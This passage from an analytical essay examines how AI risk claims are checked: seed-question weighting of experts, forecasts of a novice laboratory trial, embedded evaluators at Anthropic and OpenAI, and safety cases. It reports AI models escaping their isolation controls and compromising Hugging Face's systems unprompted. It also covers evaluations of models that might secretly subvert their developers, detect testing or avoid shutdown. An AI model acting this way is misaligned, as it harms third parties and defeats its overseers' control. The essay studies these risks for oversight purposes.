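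The seed questions may be worth asking even if the organisers then weight every expert equally. Of the 516 experts in the 49 studies, 383 scored below 0.05. When Calleo reanalysed 45 older studies, assuming their seed questions contained only half as much information as they appeared to, the share of experts below 0.05 fell from 75% to 53%. A risk assessor who receives a range from an untested expert should probably widen it.

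### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

No published AI risk assessment seems to have weighted its experts this way. The closest test is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

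| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The generalists made the best predictions, and the people who knew most about viruses made the worst. The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the virologists' error. If 30% of novices could complete the tasks without AI, the probability that five or fewer of the 76 would succeed is about one in two million. The superforecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. If the true rate were 16%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in 280.

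The evidence that one *group* is better than another is much weaker. If virologists and the other forecasters did not really differ, a gap as large as the one observed would still occur by chance 6.5% of the time in forecasts for the AI group and 18% of the time in forecasts for the internet-only group. For superforecasters compared with all the specialists, the figures are 24% and 73%. The institute also randomly resampled the forecasters many times, and the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the draws. That order is more likely than not, but it could easily change in another survey.

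The ranking also depends on which prediction is compared. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do in general, but they expected AI to make only a modest difference, while the superforecasters expected it to double the success rate. The virologists were slightly closer on the effect of AI, which is the comparison that matters for uplift. The ratio of their median forecasts, 1.3, is also close to the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated across all five tasks. "Superforecasters beat virologists" is therefore too simple a summary, although this result doesn't show that virologists are good judges of AI, because a ratio of two medians may not match what any individual forecaster believed.

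The virologists may have been wrong because they mostly see students who were selected by a university and have a supervisor to correct them. Superforecasters without that experience may start from how rarely people finish any difficult task alone. If so, knowing how laboratory work goes wrong and predicting how many people will fail are partly separate skills. An assessor might then ask virologists which steps are hard and why, and give their answers to forecasters who are good at turning reasons into numbers. The trial doesn't test this arrangement, but the arrangement would use each group for something it has shown some ability to do.

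### From near questions to rare catastrophes

The institute also looked at whether the people who predicted the trial well had different views about the danger. It scored everybody on 12 questions with known outcomes. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Before the results came out, the top 15's median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. After they learned the results, it was 0.10%, compared with 0.2% for everyone who answered again.

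This resembles Cooke's method, with the trial supplying the seed questions and a cut-off that removes four-fifths of the panel. It lowers the estimate by at most half, a small change compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. The middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the middle half of the best 15 forecasters' estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Forecasters who agreed about what novices can do in a laboratory still disagreed about almost everything else that determines the risk, such as how many people would try.

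The 12 questions also illustrate Calleo's problem. If they all concerned the same trial, a forecaster who was pessimistic about novices could do well on most of them for that reason alone, and the 12 answers might amount to only two or three independent ones. The same pessimism might have hurt the forecaster in a test of when AI would reach a given score. Most of the specialists and superforecasters surveyed before the trial had predicted that AI would succeed on the virology test years later than it did. Correcting for that mistake would raise the forecasts, while correcting for the trial results would lower them.

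In an earlier tournament, two groups disagreed widely on a question that nobody can score. Bridget Williams's report with the Forecasting Research Institute describes how, in 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about catastrophes. Among those who completed the final survey, the median superforecaster put the chance that a pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.012%. The median among seven specialists in biological risk was 1.01%, more than 80 times as high. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons.

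Scoring the two groups on laboratory leaks would therefore do little to show which of them is right about extinction. Williams says that superforecasters earned their reputation largely on short-run questions, and that nobody knows whether their skill carries over to long-run ones. The experts' skill on long-run questions is no better established. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than other specialists, and there were only seven of them. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for the separate routes. An assessor can at least ask both groups to check whether the parts add up to the total, which doesn't require waiting until 2100.

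Seed questions closer to the catastrophe would help somewhat. Forecasters could predict how many DNA suppliers will screen their customers next year, or how a repeat of the trial will turn out. After seeing the 2025 results, the institute's forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given how wrong their earlier forecasts had been. A result of 20% would be good evidence that they had overcorrected.

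### Panels without a test

Most expert panels on AI risk rely on discussion to improve their answers. One of the largest is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. For this study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations added no new precautions against AI. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

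These are averages across the panel, and Saeri and colleagues say they summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings and expose people to arguments they had missed, but it can't reveal that the whole panel is overconfident, because nobody on the panel knows the answers.

The 24 risks range from false information and unemployment to weapons, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Nobody is an expert on all of them, so an average across "AI experts" could consist largely of opinions from outside the relevant field. Anyone using the figure for weapons should first find out how many of the respondents knew about weapons, and whether their answers differed from the rest. Several experts said their ratings for the welfare of AI systems reflected uncertainty about how to apply the scale rather than a view of how important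 the risk was.

A reader can check some of the figures without any expertise. The study counts either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. At the US government's value of about $8.75 million per life, a million deaths equal a loss of nearly $9 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. Two experts could both answer 15% while one was imagining a pandemic and the other a year of heavy losses from online fraud. The 21.5% is not comparable with the forecasts of a few tenths of a per cent for a large outbreak, because those cover only one kind of disaster in one year.

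Even with practical precautions in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts may have meant a much lower figure, but 24 separate averages aren't enough to work out how much lower. Seed questions could have helped, because some of the harms already happen every year. Organisers could, for example, ask experts to estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud, then check whose ranges contain the reported figure.

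### Testing language models as forecasters

The language models that Murray and colleagues use as additional estimators are much easier to test than people, because they can answer far more seed questions in the same time. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to groups of language models, with separate weights for different subjects. When all the models were strong, a simple average or a majority vote did about as well as Cooke's weights. The weights were more useful when the researchers added unreliable models to the group, because those models could be identified from their answers to the seed questions. A small set of seed questions was enough to be useful, though a larger set made the weights for each subject more stable.

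However, a model's training data may have included the answers, so a good score on past events could come from memory. Questions about the future avoid this problem, but they take as long to resolve for a model as for a person. Models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them could add little to the answer of one. No seed question can be about an epidemic that somebody started with the help of AI, because there hasn't been one.

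## Procedures for checking claims across disciplines

Seed questions, which test experts against known answers, cannot cover an epidemic that nobody has started, but forecasters can predict the steps that would lead to one and check those predictions against what happens. Other obstacles call for different procedures: access when evidence is withheld, joint work when the checkers lack the necessary skill, and an experiment when the claim depends on tacit knowledge.

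Checking a claim with the wrong procedure wastes effort. A machine-learning evaluator could read every file in an AI company and still not know whether a beginner can keep cells alive. Bringing in a second virologist helps little if the company won't show its logs to either virologist.

Instead of writing separate reports, an AI evaluator and a virologist could work together on a laboratory trial. Before it starts, they could write down why they expect a model with a high test score to help a novice, and they could then watch some of the sessions together. Someone who has passed a test for staff who work across both fields could question them on the points each had left the other to check.

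Staged predictions work best when people disagree sharply about the next stage. Suppose one group predicts that 25% of novices with a current AI model would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues, and another predicts 7%. If six of 80 novices succeed, the result favours the lower figure by about 4,000 to one. If 12 succeed, it favours the higher figure by less than two to one, and both groups could reasonably keep their opinions. The groups should also agree beforehand how much each result would change their estimate of the risk, so that neither can dismiss the stage as irrelevant if its prediction fails.

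### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company, ideally with access comparable to an employee's. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing is not enough: a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

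An incident at OpenAI shows how a test of the finished product can come too late. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided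 it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's early results show what access to private information can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but most readers would have assumed the figure was further below two.

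METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. One index of benchmark scores showed a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

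Outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's work, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. A House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to supply the missing information, which could help other developers go faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

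The committee therefore has to depend on METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR would have reported bad news, and there is some evidence that it would. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's willingness to disagree about the threshold makes its agreement about the risk more credible.

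### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced narrower agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. They mainly concern alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend. The table summarises the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several of them from the organisations' announcements. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.

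| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; probably also its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
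| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

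Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which makes its interviews much less useful. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Apollo may soon need it, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a finding.

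### Which claims they can check

All four of OpenAI's assessors specialise in AI models. They can judge whether a test of deception is sound, whether a monitoring system misses bad behaviour, and whether a company's public figures match its private ones. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's logs could find out how the company calculated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the espionage campaign. A security specialist would then have to judge how much skill that work required. Some of the evidence might be redacted as customer data, since the hackers were using Anthropic's product.

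Evaluators cannot check other borrowed claims from company files, however many they see. OpenAI does not know whether a released virus would cause an epidemic, how many people would try to release one, or whether a smuggler could extract the key from a chip, so METR cannot find the answers in OpenAI's internal documents. To check these claims, an evaluator needs different expertise and sometimes an experiment outside the company.

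Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which can assess biological claims. But SecureBio helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test and has argued publicly that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier. If it reviewed an assessment that relied on that test, it would partly be checking its own work. A biologist who considers tacit knowledge a stronger barrier would be a useful second reviewer.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests are especially useful to people without access. If METR publishes a test that anyone can run on a released model, a university can check part of METR's work without seeing Anthropic's secrets.

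### Adversarial collaboration

Access to evidence doesn't help much when people have all seen it and still disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and agree beforehand on what would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change their minds.

One can measure how good a crux is. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, would raise it to 30% if the answer to some question were yes, and thinks a yes is 20% likely. A no must then lower the estimate to 5%, because

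0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

On average, the answer would move this person's estimate by eight percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts this with Eve, who thinks there is a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe. Her estimate would stay at 3% even if a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030, so such an attack is useless as a crux for her, though it would matter for other reasons.

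In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all of them specialists, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

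Neither the sceptics nor the concerned group moved much towards the other. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were waiting for a real demonstration of this kind, while years of progress without one would have reassured the concerned group. Yet the participants' own figures implied that even a top crux would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

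The sceptics and the concerned group in the collaboration disagreed less when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might cause such harm. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

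With only 22 participants, the study is weak evidence of how specialists in general would respond. The cruxes also needed clearer definitions. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure whether meeting one would require a system to break into secure computing clusters and run itself across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The incident at Hugging Face shows why the definitions matter, because OpenAI's models escaped their controls and compromised another company's systems, but this falls short of copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The organisers could now ask the same 22 people how far the incident changed their minds, and compare the answers with what they said in 2023.

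The dispute over tacit knowledge looks better suited to this method than the dispute over extinction, because a laboratory trial can settle part of it within months. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and the biologists at SecureBio could agree on the tasks, how long novices would have to complete them, and the success rates at which each side would revise its position.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a leading model continues. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases and acknowledges that it is hard to make them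 as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Apollo's assignment has the same structure on a small scale. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Setting the claims out this way shows how they depend on one another. If the reasoning would be undetectable, finding no subversion in tests or daily use is weak evidence that there was none.

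A safety case can record an assumption from another discipline. For example, a company might argue that its model adds little to the risk of an epidemic because DNA suppliers would refuse a suspicious order. The case should name the person who vouches for this assumption and the countries where it holds. It should also state what would prompt a review of the argument, such as a supplier filling a test order that it should have refused.

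Outside reviewers have begun to examine arguments of this type, though most of them work in AI. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research in any domain. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR instead based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key domain.

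"Any domain" includes virology and chip design, in which METR does not specialise. Specialists in those fields might know of automation that nobody has reported publicly. METR had also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for an earlier review, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not address whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence private.

OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 on subjects including laboratory planning and hacking. Such tests involve experts in the relevant field, but measuring what a model can do is different from reviewing the assumptions that connect its score to a harm. OpenAI does not seem to have published a safety case in which a virologist reviewed the biological assumptions and a chip engineer reviewed the hardware assumptions.

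Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people talk about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Writing down the claims reveals which ones are too vague to check, although putting them in a tidy diagram would not solve either problem.

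### A register of borrowed claims

The claims that a long safety case takes from other disciplines may be spread over a hundred pages. A register lists them in one table, with enough detail for someone else to start checking them. The three entries below come from biosecurity, cybersecurity and chip engineering.

| Claim | Who vouches for it | Conditions | Why outsiders cannot check it | Cheapest partial check | What would lower trust |
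|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an epidemic that people cause and that kills over 100,000 is 1.5% in 2028 | Median of the 46 specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues | AI matches a top team of virologists on a test by early 2026 | It has not happened, and test scores may not translate into laboratory success | Ask the same specialists again, now that AI has met the condition | A much lower answer, or no benefit to novices in a repeat of the trial |
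| AI can give cyber defenders a temporary advantage over attackers | OpenAI | Defenders get advanced models first and use them to repair software | Victims and attackers keep break-ins secret | For 100 serious flaws, count how often attacks began before a patch was available | A rising share of attacks that come before the patch |
| A timed reply proves that a chip is within 300 km of a server | Researchers who propose location checks | The reply takes at most 2 milliseconds, and the owner cannot copy the private key | Testing the key takes rare skills and details that the maker may not disclose | Read whether the maker's threat model covers physical attacks | An exclusion for physical attacks, or a laboratory that extracts a key |

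The biosecurity check would take each specialist perhaps an hour. It would put the question to the people who gave the 1.5% figure, which the later survey (median 0.3%) did not do.

The cybersecurity entry was the hardest to fill in because OpenAI did not define "advantage". It wrote that advances in AI "can give" defenders one, which could be true even if most defenders never benefited. OpenAI also has an interest in the claim, since it recommends putting advanced AI into defenders' hands. Counting attacks and patches makes the claim testable. If analysts compared 100 flaws from this year with 100 from last year, a rise from 20% to 40% in the share attacked before a patch would be clear, but a rise to 25% could easily be chance. Both samples would miss attacks that nobody discovered.

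An assessor with a policy background could check in an afternoon, at no cost, whether a chip maker's security claim excludes physical attacks. If it does, the claim needs independent testing before it can support an export rule. If the claim covers physical attacks, the assessor still has only the maker's word for it, and should ask who has attacked the chip in a laboratory.

Each entry also needs a date and a person responsible for updating it, since a new model or attack can suddenly change the conditions. If an entry is too sensitive to publish, a hash commitment makes it possible to prove later that nobody rewrote it.

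### What the procedures cost

METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit, as it is for software vulnerabilities. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company's risk estimate was wrong, because publishing that finding gives an attacker nothing to use.

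Every evaluator with access is another place secrets could be stolen from, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. If five evaluators each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%.

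Evaluators may come to share the interests of the company they evaluate, a problem called capture. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, depends on Anthropic's permission, and has employees with close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has published disagreements with the company, so the criticism doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but it does show that METR has little protection if Anthropic wants to end the arrangement.

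Money could make capture worse. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. A firm that has invested that much needs AI companies to keep giving it access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove only part of this pressure, so someone other than the AI company would also have to control access.

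Outside evaluations can give false assurance. People who hear that METR reviewed a company's report may assume that it checked the biology too. The label "independently evaluated" could also lead a government to drop its own check, leaving it worse informed than before. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report will cover only released models, so a favourable report would not be evidence that the internal model was safe. Evaluators can reduce these misunderstandings by listing, at the front of each report, the claims it borrows and the models it does not cover.
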